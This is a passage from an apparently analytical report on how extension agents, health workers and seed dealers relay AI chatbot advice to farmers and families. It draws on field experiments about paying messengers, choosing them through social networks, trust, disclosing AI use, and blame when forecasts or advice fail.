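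It becomes harder to tell why a harvest was good or bad, because the model is now another possible cause. The worker also now has developers and donors above her who want evidence that people use the tool. The farmer's opinion of the advice may still not reach any of them.

### Small rewards in Malawi

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, tested whether payment changes how much messengers do. Their experiment covered 168 Malawian villages, 48 of which served as a control group. In the other 120, the government's extension agents learned about one of two techniques: pit planting in dry districts, or a method of composting crop residues in wetter ones. Chance determined who then had the job of spreading it in each village:

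- the extension agent alone
- one lead farmer, whom the agent chose as a literate community leader and early adopter
- five "peer farmers", whom villagers nominated as ordinary members of different social groups.

Half of the messengers of each type could earn a reward. In the first year, they earned it if villagers' average score in a test on the technique rose by 20 percentage points, and in the second year if the share of villagers using the technique rose by 20 points. The reward was a bicycle for agents, a large bag of fertiliser for lead farmers and a package of legume seeds for each peer farmer. The rewards were worth about $80 per village for each type of messenger, so the five peer farmers together could earn as much as one lead farmer.

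The table shows, in percentage points, how far villagers exceeded the control group in knowledge after one year and in use of the techniques after two. It omits composting without rewards because no type of messenger had a clear effect on it.

| Messenger | Knowledge, no reward | Knowledge, reward | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, reward | Composting, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 18–20 | 6 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
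| One lead farmer | 7–9 | 8 | About 0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Five peer farmers | 3 | 12 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 26.1 |

Peer farmers achieved more than anyone else with a reward, but almost nothing without one. The reward first affected how much they learned themselves. BenYishay and Mobarak also tested people who would have been peer farmers in the other villages. Without a reward, trained peer farmers knew little more than these untrained counterparts. A reward roughly doubled the trained farmers' scores and more than doubled the share of villagers who said their messengers had held a training session or demonstration.

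When BenYishay and Mobarak compared villages with similar numbers of messengers per household, use of the techniques was 23 points higher with rewarded peer farmers than with rewarded lead farmers, so having five messengers instead of one does not fully explain the difference. Villagers did not trust the peer farmers less for being paid, and rated the rewarded ones as more honest and knowledgeable than the unrewarded ones.

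The case for rewarding professional agents is weaker. In the first year, villagers learned less from rewarded agents than from unrewarded ones, which BenYishay and Mobarak call surprising and do not explain. This did not last into the second year. *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, gives different figures from the working paper used here, but both rank rewarded peer farmers first. The summary reports gains of 14 points for pit planting and 39 for composting with rewarded peer farmers, and no gain in pit planting with extension agents.

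These results matter for Ulangizi, which relies on lead farmers. In the experiment, no one took up pit planting unless lead farmers received a reward, but the lead farmers taught villagers about as much without one.

### What a messenger's effort buys

Earlier economic models assumed that farmers learn for free by watching their neighbours' fields. BenYishay and Mobarak's model adds a messenger who decides how much effort to make. Farmers differ in their growing conditions, which the model represents as positions on a line. The messenger is at x and the listener at θ. The messenger chooses how precise to make the advice, ρ, and greater precision costs more effort. The listener adopts the new technique if

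(x − θ)² ≤ ρ² / [1/(1 − q) − 1/σ²].

Here q is the profit from the old method, on a scale where the new method yields 1 when used perfectly. σ² is how uncertain the listener was beforehand about how to use the new method. The formula applies when that uncertainty is large enough to stop the listener from adopting the new method without help.

Taking square roots shows that the reach of the advice is proportional to ρ, so a messenger who doubles the precision of her advice can persuade farmers whose conditions differ from hers by twice as much. If she makes no effort (ρ = 0), she persuades nobody whose conditions differ from hers. A messenger whose farm resembles most others in the village needs less effort to earn a given reward, which would explain why peer farmers responded so strongly.

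The messenger has to learn the technique as well as explain it. A chatbot makes the learning easier, since she can look up the depth of a pit instead of remembering it, but it does much less to reduce the time she spends walking to farms and giving demonstrations. A programme could test whether learning is the main obstacle by giving a chatbot to unrewarded peer farmers. If they then taught more, it probably was. Otherwise, a better model would be unlikely to help, and the programme would do better to spend its money on rewards.

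### Training the messenger is not enough

*Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) tested whether better training would make contact farmers in Mozambique more effective. Every village in the experiment had contact farmers and access to the same extension service. In some villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new technique, so they no longer depended on what the local agent chose to tell them. Trained contact farmers were much more likely than untrained ones to adopt the technique, but this had little effect on their neighbours.

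There were exceptions. An earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing?*, reports that other men did take up the one technique they thought saved labour, with an effect size of 75%. Preliminary results under the same main title suggest that having a woman as contact farmer raised the number of techniques women adopted by 10%. People may need little persuasion to adopt a practice with an obvious benefit, but other practices need a messenger who talks to the people concerned.

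The course in Mozambique gave contact farmers accurate information directly, roughly as a chatbot gives it to a frontline worker. This avoided the losses that Niu and Ragasa measured between researchers and agents. The contact farmers used the advice on their own land but mostly did not pass it on. A programme that judged its AI tool by how much the workers liked and used it could miss the same failure to pass advice on.

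### Choosing messengers by whom they know

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2016), in *Making networks work for policy*, studied whether it matters which farmers are trained. They asked 18,926 people in 200 Malawian villages whom they talked to about farming, and mapped each village's social network from the answers. Extension agents then trained two farmers per village in pit planting. In 50 villages the agents chose the two as they normally would, usually with help from village leaders. In 100 villages a computer chose the pair whose position in the network should spread the technique furthest. In the remaining 50 the computer chose the pair using the distance between farms as a cheap substitute for the network map.

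The computer's choice is based on a threshold model, in which people adopt a practice once enough of their contacts have. Suppose a village has 100 farmers and each of two trained farmers talks to 14 of them, about the average for the pairs that agents chose. If the two have unrelated circles of contacts, about two people will know both and 24 will know only one. If they have the same contacts, all 14 will know both. Separate circles are better when one example is enough to persuade people, because about 26 people hear of the technique instead of 14. When people need two examples, the shared circle can persuade 14 people and the separate ones only about two.

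Over three years, the share of farmers in the villages using pit planting rose from zero to about 10%. Adoption was 3 to 4 percentage points higher where the computer had chosen the messengers from the network map than where agents had chosen them. The agents' knowledge of who was keen or persuasive did not make up the difference, and the farmers they chose were no more likely to use the technique themselves than those the computer chose. Choosing messengers by distance also increased adoption somewhat. But mapping a network means interviewing most households, and Beaman and colleagues present their method as a way to understand how practices spread, rather than one for ministries to copy.

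The trained farmers received a gift worth $8 if they used pit planting in the first year, and nothing for persuading others. So techniques can spread without rewards for teaching, although BenYishay and Mobarak's results might suggest otherwise. One possible reason is that the gift led farmers to dig pits where neighbours could see them. About 30% of the trained farmers used the technique, and villagers in group discussions said they would adopt it after seeing it in a friend's field. In Mozambique, however, few neighbours followed the contact farmers' example, so a visible example does not always work.

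Much AI advice cannot be learned by looking at the results. A neighbour who sees a healthy goat, for example, cannot tell what dose of medicine it was given. For this kind of advice, programmes can rely less on demonstration and more on someone being willing to explain it.

AI also complicates the threshold model. People who wait to hear from two sources are in effect seeking confirmation, but two agents may have put the same question to the same chatbot. A farmer who hears from both will think that two people agree, when both may be repeating one mistake. Workers could reduce this risk by telling recipients where an answer came from.

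### Seed dealers and their conflict of interest

Dealers who sell seed and pesticide already have a reason to talk to farmers. Dar, de Janvry and colleagues (2024), in *Private Input Suppliers*, compared dealers with India's public extension service as a way to spread news about a new seed variety. Adoption was over 50% higher where the researchers informed dealers than where they followed the government's usual approach. Informed dealers were more likely to stock the variety and to tell customers about it. The farmers they persuaded tended to be those who stood to gain most. Dar and colleagues think the prospect of higher sales most likely motivated the dealers.

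Distance does not seem to explain the result. Figures in the study's *Online Appendix for Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption* imply that farmers in the dealer areas lived about 4.4 km from the nearest informed dealer, while those in the comparison areas lived about 4.9 km from the nearest place where farmers were growing the seed through the government's programme.

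Passing on the advice in this experiment could help both farmers and dealers, because the advice was to buy something the dealers could sell. If a chatbot tells a dealer that a customer's maize has too few caterpillars to justify spraying, repeating the answer costs him a sale. He also has little reason to mention pit planting, which requires labour but no purchases, or a cheaper product that only his competitor stocks. His interest in sales could make him more or less likely to pass on precautions. A dealer who sells gloves has a better reason to mention them than an extension agent does, but telling a customer to wait two weeks between spraying and harvest may put her off the product.

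The evidence against dealers is less direct than the evidence for them. Davis and colleagues, like Anderson and Feder, count sales among the motives that distort extension, though neither source measures how often sellers give bad advice. But a dealer who depends on repeat customers may lose them if his advice fails and they can tell he was at fault.

The International Growth Centre brief *Seeding success* describes a study in which researchers posing as customers bought fertiliser and maize seed from small shops across Uganda. The fertiliser contained a third less nitrogen than advertised, and the hybrid seed performed as if half of each bag were ordinary seed. Genuine products would have earned farmers an average return of over 50%, but only 1% of the fertiliser samples would have earned more than 10%. Buyers could not judge quality by price.

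According to the brief, the shopkeepers may not be at fault, since the products may have deteriorated or been diluted before reaching them. But whoever is at fault, the crop gets only two-thirds of the intended nitrogen even if a chatbot recommends the right amount of fertiliser and the dealer repeats it exactly. The farmer may then reasonably conclude that the advice was wrong.

Anderson and Feder suggest leaving information closely tied to a product to the private sector, which fits the Indian result. For AI tools, this would mean using dealers to spread news of a tested seed, but not to diagnose a sick crop and sell the cure. If a programme gives dealers a diagnostic chatbot, it could send the full answer to the customer's phone, including the options that require no purchase.

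### Opinion leaders among health professionals

Health researchers have tested a different kind of messenger, the colleague whose judgement other clinicians already respect. Gerd Flodgren and colleagues reviewed 24 of these trials in *Local opinion leaders* (2019) for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. In each trial, such a colleague promoted practices with good evidence behind them. In the 18 trials that allowed the main comparison, adherence to recommended practice improved by a median of 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6.

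A gain of that size is useful, but the spread makes it hard to predict what any one programme would achieve. Most trial reports gave little detail about what the opinion leaders did, so the review could not identify the best way to use them. All the trials took place in high-income countries.

The Cochrane trials of opinion leaders also measured influence on other professionals, which is different from persuading a patient. The closest parallel in AI-assisted care is the Penda clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians left much of the model's good advice unused. A respected colleague who explained which alerts deserve attention might change that. She would do harm if she simply urged everyone to follow the model more often, because clinicians would also accept more of its mistakes. Opinion leaders in the Cochrane trials did not face this problem, since they were promoting practices that other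 people had already checked.

### Choosing workers to relay AI advice

The messengers in the farming experiments also carried advice that experts had approved beforehand, so their job was to persuade. A worker with a chatbot has to judge the advice as well, and the qualities that make someone a good messenger may not make them good at judging. The peer farmers in BenYishay and Mobarak's experiment did not need to be able to read, but a worker who checks a dose against a label does.

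A programme could therefore have an extension agent or specialist check the model's answer, and reward several ordinary farmers for spreading it. This adds a link to the chain, and some of the advice is lost each time it is retold. The arrangement makes most sense for advice that many people need at once, such as what to do about an outbreak of armyworm. For one sick goat, it would be quicker for the person who checks the answer to explain it to the owner.

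The messenger's effort may also matter less when the recipient has asked for help. The Malawian messengers had to interest people in a technique they had never heard of, while the owner of a sick goat comes to the agent for an answer. The agent's motivation is then more likely to affect work the owner didn't ask for, such as explaining precautions or returning a week later.

### Paying for results without paying for errors

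Rewarding adoption worked in Malawi because the researchers had good reason to think the techniques were sound. The same reward attached to AI advice would pay workers to pass on the model's errors too. Suppose a worker earns w for each recipient who follows the advice. Let π be her own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, t the chance that someone traces a failure to her, and L what she loses if they do. A worker who cared only about money would pass the advice on whenever

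w > π × t × L.

A frontline worker might earn $1 per recipient and lose $40 if someone traced a failure to her. If a failure had a 2% chance of being traced, she would pass on advice she knew to be wrong, because her expected loss would be only 80 cents. If the chance were 20%, she would withhold any advice she thought was more than one-in-eight likely to be wrong. Most workers care about the people they advise and do better than this, but the calculation shows why Anderson and Feder's problem of attribution becomes more serious once a programme pays for adoption.

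Beaman and colleagues also trained farmers to leave crop residues on the soil, and use of that method fell in the second year. They suggest that some trained farmers may have been advising their neighbours against it, in which case adoption was the wrong measure of how well the message spread. Likewise, a manager who counts adoption would see a frontline worker as failing if she rejected a bad answer and warned her neighbours about it.

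BenYishay and Mobarak's first-year reward for knowledge is a better starting point. A programme could interview a random sample of recipients and pay the worker if those recipients knew the correct dose, the precautions and when to do nothing. An independent expert would have to set the correct answers, because a test based on the chatbot's replies would reward workers for repeating its mistakes. BenYishay and Mobarak interviewed different households in each round, which made it harder for messengers to earn the reward by coaching a few families.

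Such tests are imprecise for individual workers. Suppose a programme interviews 25 households per village, as the Malawian researchers did, and pays the worker if at least 20% of them use a previously unknown technique. A worker who had persuaded 20% of the village would earn the payment about 58% of the time, and one who had persuaded 10% would earn it about 10% of the time. Paying in proportion to the result would reduce the role of luck and keep workers trying when a single threshold would be out of reach. Where peer farmers were rewarded, the average gain in pit planting was about 10 percentage points, half of what the second-year reward required.

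### Making workers answer to recipients

Supervisors could also let recipients judge the worker. The IGC brief describes a system in rural Pakistan that asked farmers whether a government vet's artificial insemination of their animal had worked, and shared the results with other farmers. The vets' success rates rose by 27%, and farmers became more likely to use them again. Murphy (2018), in *Improving extension services to increase smallholder productivity*, concludes that letting farmers comment on training can increase their engagement.

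Ratings work unusually well for insemination because the farmer soon knows whether the animal is pregnant and which vet did the work. Pest advice is harder for farmers to judge, since armyworm may disappear after rain whatever the agent recommended. They can still reliably report whether the agent came, looked at the crop, explained the precautions and returned. Rating agents on these tasks would give them a reason to do the parts of the job that a query log cannot record, though a good score would not prove that the advice was right.

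## Whose word the recipient trusts

A farmer can judge much of what an extension agent does on a visit, but she usually cannot tell whether a language model gave the right dose. When she follows AI advice that the agent has passed on, she does so mostly because she trusts the agent.

### What a recipient can judge

Persuasion researchers usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise, honesty and a shared interest in how things turn out. A recipient can judge all three from her history with a worker she knows, but she has no such history with the model. She remembers whether the worker's earlier advice worked, notices whether he ever admits to not knowing something, and may find out that he earns commission on the pesticide he recommends.

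*What is trust?* summarises interviews with farmers and other experts in African agriculture, which give a rough idea of what people look for in those they trust. Integrity accounted for 31% of their answers, delivering on promises for 21%, capability for 19%, mutual benefit for 14%, transparency for 13% and humanitarian motives for 2%. If integrity and transparency count as honesty, and capability and delivering on promises count as expertise, honesty came up slightly more often (44% against 40%). Many of the answers concerned partnerships between organisations, so the shares may differ for trust in a visiting agent.

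Farmers turn to advisers because they cannot master everything themselves, which also means they cannot easily check what they hear. *Trust dynamics among aquaculture producers and regulators in the midwestern United States* describes the expert as having knowledge that the farmer lacks. Farmers then rely on other signs, such as the adviser's age or familiarity. In *Motivations and Barriers for Veterinarians When Facilitating Fertility Management*, British vets said that clients ignored young colleagues and then accepted the same advice from somebody with grey hair. Vets the farmer had never met could also expect more resistance. Similarly, an Indian village health worker told Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, that villagers felt more connected to her than to the nurse-midwife, who has more training.

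Grey hair is a reasonable clue to the quality of a vet's own advice, because it suggests years of similar cases, but it is a much poorer clue to the quality of advice the vet got from a chatbot. An agent may have earned her reputation over twenty years and started using the tool last month. Her record would still be relevant if she caught most of the model's errors, but the health workers in Kano could hardly tell good recommendations from bad ones. A good reputation can make people more willing to act on a wrong answer without making errors any less likely.

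### Which messengers farmers learn from

Trust also affects how much people learn. In *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?*, Ngoma, Mulungu and colleagues (2024) tested this with farmers in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They measured trust with a standard game in which one player decides how much money to give another, who can return a share of the gains. They then randomly assigned farmers to be trained in conservation agriculture by a public extension agent, a private one or a fellow farmer, and tested what the farmers had learned.

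Farmers who trusted the public agent or the fellow farmer scored 3 percentage points higher on tests. Trust cannot be assigned at random, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between trusting and wary farmers. The choice of trainer mattered more. Fellow farmers raised scores by 19 points in Zambia but lowered them by 10 in Zimbabwe, where public agents raised them by 12.

Other studies also differ on who makes the best messenger. In a randomised training experiment in Ethiopia, Mesfin, Tessema and colleagues found that farmers learned more from extension agents than from model farmers, and that trust helped determine how much they learned. *The Role of Trust in Knowledge Acquisition* (Buck and Alwang, 2006) found that Ecuadorian farmers played the money game differently with agricultural technicians than with members of their own community, and that women tended to favour the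 technicians. But *Have farmers had enough of experts?* found that European farmers who wanted to learn about soil often preferred other farmers, and attributes this to practical experience and the belief that neighbours have no conflict of interest.

The same fact about an adviser can make people trust them more or less. European farmers were wary of commercial advice, whereas a grower quoted in *Growers' perceptions and attitudes towards fungicide resistance extension services* trusted an agronomist partly because his advice was a "paid service". A programme that wants people to believe its workers would have to find out locally whom people already believe, but this would help bad AI advice gain acceptance as much as good advice.

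### A chatbot's words in a person's mouth

Psychologists have tested how people react when a person speaks a machine's words. The idea goes back to Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people repeat lines he fed them through an earpiece. In one trial he spoke through children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed.

Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie adapted Milgram's method so that a person spoke a chatbot's words, and they called the result an "echoborg". In two of the three experiments in their paper *A truly human interface* (2015), participants talked for ten minutes with a graduate student who repeated the chatbot's replies from a hidden earpiece. A researcher in the next room typed the participant's words into the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone. Other participants also spoke to the chatbot for ten minutes but read its replies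 on a screen. In the remaining experiment, participants typed questions to two partners, one human and one chatbot, and either read the answers or heard two students speak them.

| What participants knew | What the researchers counted | Replies on a screen | Replies from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Those who picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner was either relaying a chatbot or imitating one | Those who thought it was an imitation | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
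| Nothing about chatbots | Those who sensed a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The last row is closest to the case of a worker who consults a model privately. The chatbots often talked nonsense, and most people who read it on a screen realised that it came from a chatbot. Those who heard it from a person looked for a human explanation. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about shy people or people with a disability. Similarly, a farmer who hears something odd from an agent may conclude that the agent is tired or has misspoken, when the model is at fault.

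These experiments measured whether people recognised a machine, not whether they believed it or took its advice. Participants were less comfortable with the human speaker, rating their comfort at 3.4 out of 10 with the student and 5.5 with the screen. A fluent model would make the conversation less awkward and leave recipients with even fewer signs that a machine had written the words.

There is some direct evidence that people accept instructions more readily from a human voice. Clark, Ofemile and colleagues compared human and synthesised voices for software that gave instructions in deliberately vague language. People resisted the vagueness in both voices but reacted better to the human one. They might therefore accept a "probably" from a worker that would irritate them from a phone.

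Corti and Gillespie also looked at how hard people try to understand what they hear. Corti, in *Developing the cyranoid method*, his doctoral thesis, reports 108 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot. Half of the participants, roughly, heard a person speak its words and the rest read them, and in each group some knew about the chatbot and some did not. Knowing that a machine had chosen the words cut the odds that a participant would ask for clarification by 41%. Reading them on a screen cut the odds by 32%. (A university summary, LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, says that the presence of a person made no difference, but the thesis figures contradict it.)

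Recipients who believe the words are the worker's own may ask more questions, and a worker who has to explain "two capfuls" might notice that she left something out. But Corti counted questions that clear up confusion, such as "What do you mean by that?" These may not catch a wrong dose, because a farmer can understand the instruction perfectly and have nothing to ask.

### Citing the AI to doubtful families

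Sometimes workers instead use the AI tool to support their own word. The community health workers in the earlier studies that Wadhwa et al. cite valued this support even when they could not understand the tool's explanation of its output.

Sehgal and colleagues found out why India's ASHAs might want such backing. They studied 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan with 7 to 21 years of experience. Each first took an unannounced phone call from an actor playing a woman who needed advice on contraception or sterilisation and faced opposition at home. The ASHAs then gave interviews and tried a chatbot that played a similar woman so they could practise difficult conversations.

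One ASHA described going to the same household four or five times without success. During the calls, many ASHAs responded to worries about money, housework or old age by repeating health risks. When a caller said she needed a son to support her in old age, an ASHA told her that daughters were the sons now and that another pregnancy was risky. When another caller asked how to convince her husband and mother-in-law, the ASHA promised to explain things to them and then asked if there was any other problem.

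In interviews after trying the chatbot, two of the 20 ASHAs proposed playing its audio to reluctant relatives. "This recording is there, will make them listen," one said. The woman in the recording would have been fictional, generated by the model for training. The researchers did not see anyone do this. The ASHAs were not heavy users of AI. Nineteen had heard of ASHA Saheli, a chatbot that answers their medical questions, but none had used it in the past month.

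A recording might impress a mother-in-law, but it would not settle who will cook while her daughter-in-law recovers. A model's answer could still help with some questions. The ASHAs' estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from about a week to two months, and no ASHA said she was unsure. One told a caller that a contraceptive injection would not affect her periods, although changes to periods are a well-known side effect. A woman who believes this and then finds that her periods change has good reason to doubt the next thing the ASHA tells her. An ASHA who used a model to correct her own facts would be more trustworthy, whether or not she told anyone about it.

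Using the model to win an argument is riskier, because ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, and India has a history of coercive family planning. Sehgal and colleagues count an informed refusal as a good outcome of counselling. They recommend keeping AI audio out of home visits unless a programme has arranged for consent, disclosure and medical checks, and the woman can refuse to have AI involved. It is also unclear whether citing the AI works, because nobody in these studies asked the families what they thought of it.

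### What happens when people admit to using AI

Experiments in richer countries suggest that mentioning AI makes people trust a professional less. In January 2025, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 1,276 American adults mock advertisements for a family doctor. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Participants rated the doctor on five-point scales, according to HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* (2025). Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* reports that every mention of AI lowered the ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment.

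Even administrative use lowered the ratings, although software that schedules appointments poses little risk of a wrong diagnosis. The participants seem to have reacted to AI in general more than to any danger to themselves. They knew nothing else about the doctor, so a sentence about AI probably influenced them more than it would someone who had been the doctor's patient for ten years. In a summary, the University of Würzburg implies that the effect on trust was small, but warns that small losses can add up as more doctors use AI.

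Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments with other occupations. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. Rewording the disclosure, presenting it as voluntary or mandatory, and telling people beforehand did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

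Glessmer (2025), an academic who discusses the paper on her blog, notes that people had less trust in a person who admitted using AI than in an AI working alone, so dislike of machines does not fully explain these results. She also cites research in which students wanted their teachers to be open about using AI. People may therefore want others to disclose their use of AI, but trust them less when they do.

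Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), offers an explanation. Disclosure made people see the work as less typical of how the job is done, the person who did it as less committed to the job, and the result as less authentically that person's own. Each of these judgements lowered trust.

On this account, the penalty may be smaller for a support agent in Malawi. A farmer who watches him take out the same phone every week will come to see it as a normal part of his job. An agent who climbs a hill to find a signal is also not obviously taking the easy way out. If he could not have answered the question without the chatbot, mentioning it may even make his answer more believable. But this is a guess, because nobody appears to have run a disclosure experiment with the clients of extension agents or community health workers.

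### Whether to tell the recipient

A worker who discloses the tool may lose trust, and one who keeps quiet deprives the recipient of a reason to check. Workers who think only of their own standing will often keep quiet. If telling costs d points of trust, discovery costs e, and the chance of discovery is q, silence is the better bet whenever

q × e < d.

If disclosing AI use lowered a recipient's trust by 15 points and being found out lowered it by 25, a worker trying to keep that trust would stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 60%. A caseworker who looks things up before the client arrives is very unlikely to be found out, while someone who reads answers aloud from a phone already has been. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure encourages concealment and falls on the people who follow the rules.

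The best argument for staying silent about the AI is that the worker has made the advice her own. Patients don't expect a nurse to list the books she consulted, and patients in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult dealt with a clinician and never saw the tool. Disclosure could also put people off good advice. Suppose 92 of 100 recipients get good advice and 8 get wrong advice, and disclosure lowers the share who follow it from 80% to 65% in both groups. About 14 fewer people would then follow good advice, and about one fewer would follow wrong advice. If following wrong advice does 1 unit of harm and following good advice does 0.2 units of good, disclosure would lose about 2.8 units of benefit and prevent 1.2 units of harm.

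That calculation assumes that recipients become more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. To make up for the same loss of benefit, disclosure would have to stop 2.8 of the 6.4 people who would otherwise have acted on wrong advice. Recipients could manage that only if they had something to check. A farmer who is told "The chatbot suggested this" has very little to check, whereas "The chatbot suggested 35 ml, so make sure the label says the same" tells her what to do, if somebody in her household can read the label.

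Some reasons to disclose the use of AI do not depend on this arithmetic. Some people may not want AI involved in a decision about sterilisation, and they cannot refuse something they don't know about. The comparison with a reference book also fails when the worker could not have judged the answer herself, because her name on the advice then makes the recipient more confident in it even though she could do little to check it.

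Disclosure therefore matters most when a worker passes on an answer beyond her own knowledge, and least when she has made her own plan and the model's answer merely matches it. Reis and his co-authors advise doctors to address patients' concerns and explain the benefits when they mention AI. That is sensible, but Schilke and Reimann tried to reduce the penalty and failed, which suggests that better wording alone will not remove it.

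It would be fairer for a programme to announce the tool on behalf of all its workers than to let each of them decide whether to disclose it. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* acknowledges that experts disagree on whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory. It is also unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common. If people lose trust partly because using AI seems unusual, routine disclosure might gradually reduce that loss.

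### What one failure does to trust

When advice fails, a recipient who knows about the tool can divide her doubts between the worker and the model. One who doesn't know can doubt only the worker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

new odds that the source is good = old odds × (chance of failure if the source is good ÷ chance of failure if it is bad).

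Suppose a farmer who has never heard of the chatbot is 80% sure her agent is a good adviser, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks advice fails 6% of the time when it comes from a good adviser and 24% of the time when it comes from a bad one. After one failure, the odds fall by a factor of four to 1 to 1, so she is now only 50% sure the agent is good.

The farmer's neighbour knows about the chatbot. He is 80% sure that the agent is careful and, separately, 80% sure that the chatbot is good. He thinks that a good chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a bad one 40%, and that a careful agent passes on half of the wrong answers while a careless one passes on all of them. Like her, he expects just under 10% of the advice to fail. A failure cuts his odds that the chatbot is good to a quarter of what they were, and his odds that the agent is careful to half.

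| Confidence in | At first | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, if the recipient doesn't know about the chatbot | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| The agent, if the recipient knows | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| The chatbot, if the recipient knows | 80% | 50% | 20% |

In this example, disclosure protects the agent's reputation but harms the chatbot's. That harm can spread, because someone who loses confidence in the chatbot has reason to doubt every agent who uses it. If they blame only the agent, they can go to another one and get the same mistake.

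It also matters when the farmer learns about the chatbot. If she finds out after the failure, she may decide that her agent was less careless than she thought, but also less honest. Suppose she was 90% sure that the agent was honest, and believes that honest agents would keep quiet about a chatbot 20% of the time and dishonest ones 80%. Her confidence in the agent's honesty would then fall to 69%. And if an agent mentions the chatbot only when its advice has failed, recipients hear about its mistakes and never its successes.

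Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist, told the Associated Press that "if it fails even once, many farmers may never try it again" (published in The Star as *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate*). In the example, one failure leaves the neighbour with 50% confidence in the chatbot, which is a serious loss but far from giving up on it. Trust is especially fragile where people have heard that AI hardly ever makes mistakes. If somebody had told the neighbour that a good chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, the same failure would have cut his confidence from 80% to 9%.

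Even a rational listener is slow to regain trust, because she expected success anyway. The farmer whose confidence in her agent has dropped to 50% would have to see seven pieces of advice in a row succeed to be 80% sure again. If she stops asking after the first failure, she won't see any of those successes. She may also have too little to risk another mistake. The same report describes Alex Maere, whose corn harvest fell from 850 kilograms to 8 after a cyclone. He followed the chatbot's suggestion to plant potatoes and sold more than $800 worth, but another failed crop could have ruined him.

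Mvalo was giving an opinion, and no published field study appears to have tracked recipients' trust in a worker or a tool after AI advice failed. Failures are also harder to interpret in practice than in the example. The less sure a farmer is that the advice was at fault, the less her trust in anyone should change.

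## Who is blamed when advice fails

A recipient who no longer trusts a worker can ask somebody else next time. Blame concerns harm already done, and a worker who is blamed can lose her job or her standing in the village. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of AI accidents on a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle. Malle argues that how much people blame someone for unintended harm depends on whether that person helped cause it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it.

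A farmer whose crop dies after an agent's visit will usually see three reasons to blame him. He told her what to spray, and giving sound advice is his job. If she has never heard of the chatbot, she will also assume that he worked out the dose himself and could have got it right. He may not have been able to, but she has no way of knowing that. The agent does know, and he can foresee before he speaks that he will get the blame if the crop fails.

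### Failed rainfall forecasts in Brazil and Zimbabwe

Officials were passing uncertain expert advice to farmers long before chatbots existed. In Ceará, a drought-prone state in north-eastern Brazil, a government agency called Funceme began issuing regular seasonal rainfall forecasts in the early 1990s. For *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues surveyed 484 rural families there in 1998 and 120 in 2000, and interviewed officials and extension staff about how people used the forecasts.

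Each forecast gave a likelihood for each of five categories of seasonal rainfall, two above normal and two below. In their headlines, journalists often reduced this to a promise of rain or drought.

Funceme's reputation peaked in 1992, when it forecast a drought and the state government prepared for it. According to a widely repeated account, that year's grain harvest was 80% of the average, compared with 15% in an earlier drought without a forecast. Lemos and colleagues found that the figures were 61% and 36%, so the agency probably got more credit than it deserved. It then forecast that the drought would end in 1993, but that season was one of the driest in the state's history. Funceme's president left soon afterwards.

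In 1997 the signs were hard to read, and the agency cautiously forecast below-average, unevenly distributed rain. When it rained early in the season, critics called the forecast wrong. The rain then stopped and the forecast proved right, but the impression that it was wrong lasted, so the agency's caution did little to protect it. If a frontline worker says "probably" and the word is lost when others repeat her advice, as most expressions of doubt were in the voice message experiments, she cannot rely on it to excuse her later.

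Funceme had also encouraged people to expect too much. Its scientists publicly claimed to be better than the local "rain prophets", who predict the season from signs in nature, and people forgave the prophets' mistakes more easily. People could likewise be less forgiving of agents whose programme advertises its chatbot as highly accurate.

The worst damage came from a seed programme in which the state supplied small farmers with good seed only after a Funceme computer model showed that the soil was moist enough. In 1997 the government promised to distribute all the seed by 18 January, but distribution began in late February and reached some areas only in April, when the planting season was over. The rural development department decided when to release the seed, but officials found it convenient that Funceme "had not declared winter yet", and the public turned its anger on Funceme.

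Farmers collected the seed from local extension offices, but the forecasting agency, Funceme, often became the scapegoat. Nearly every household followed its forecasts on radio or television, so people could blame Funceme as well as the local official. A farmer who gets a chatbot's advice from a support agent may know of no one to blame but the agent.

Withholding help also angered people. Extension staff and union leaders said that having rain but no seed was the "worst possible scenario". One farmer said, "even if I plant and lose, at least I have a chance."

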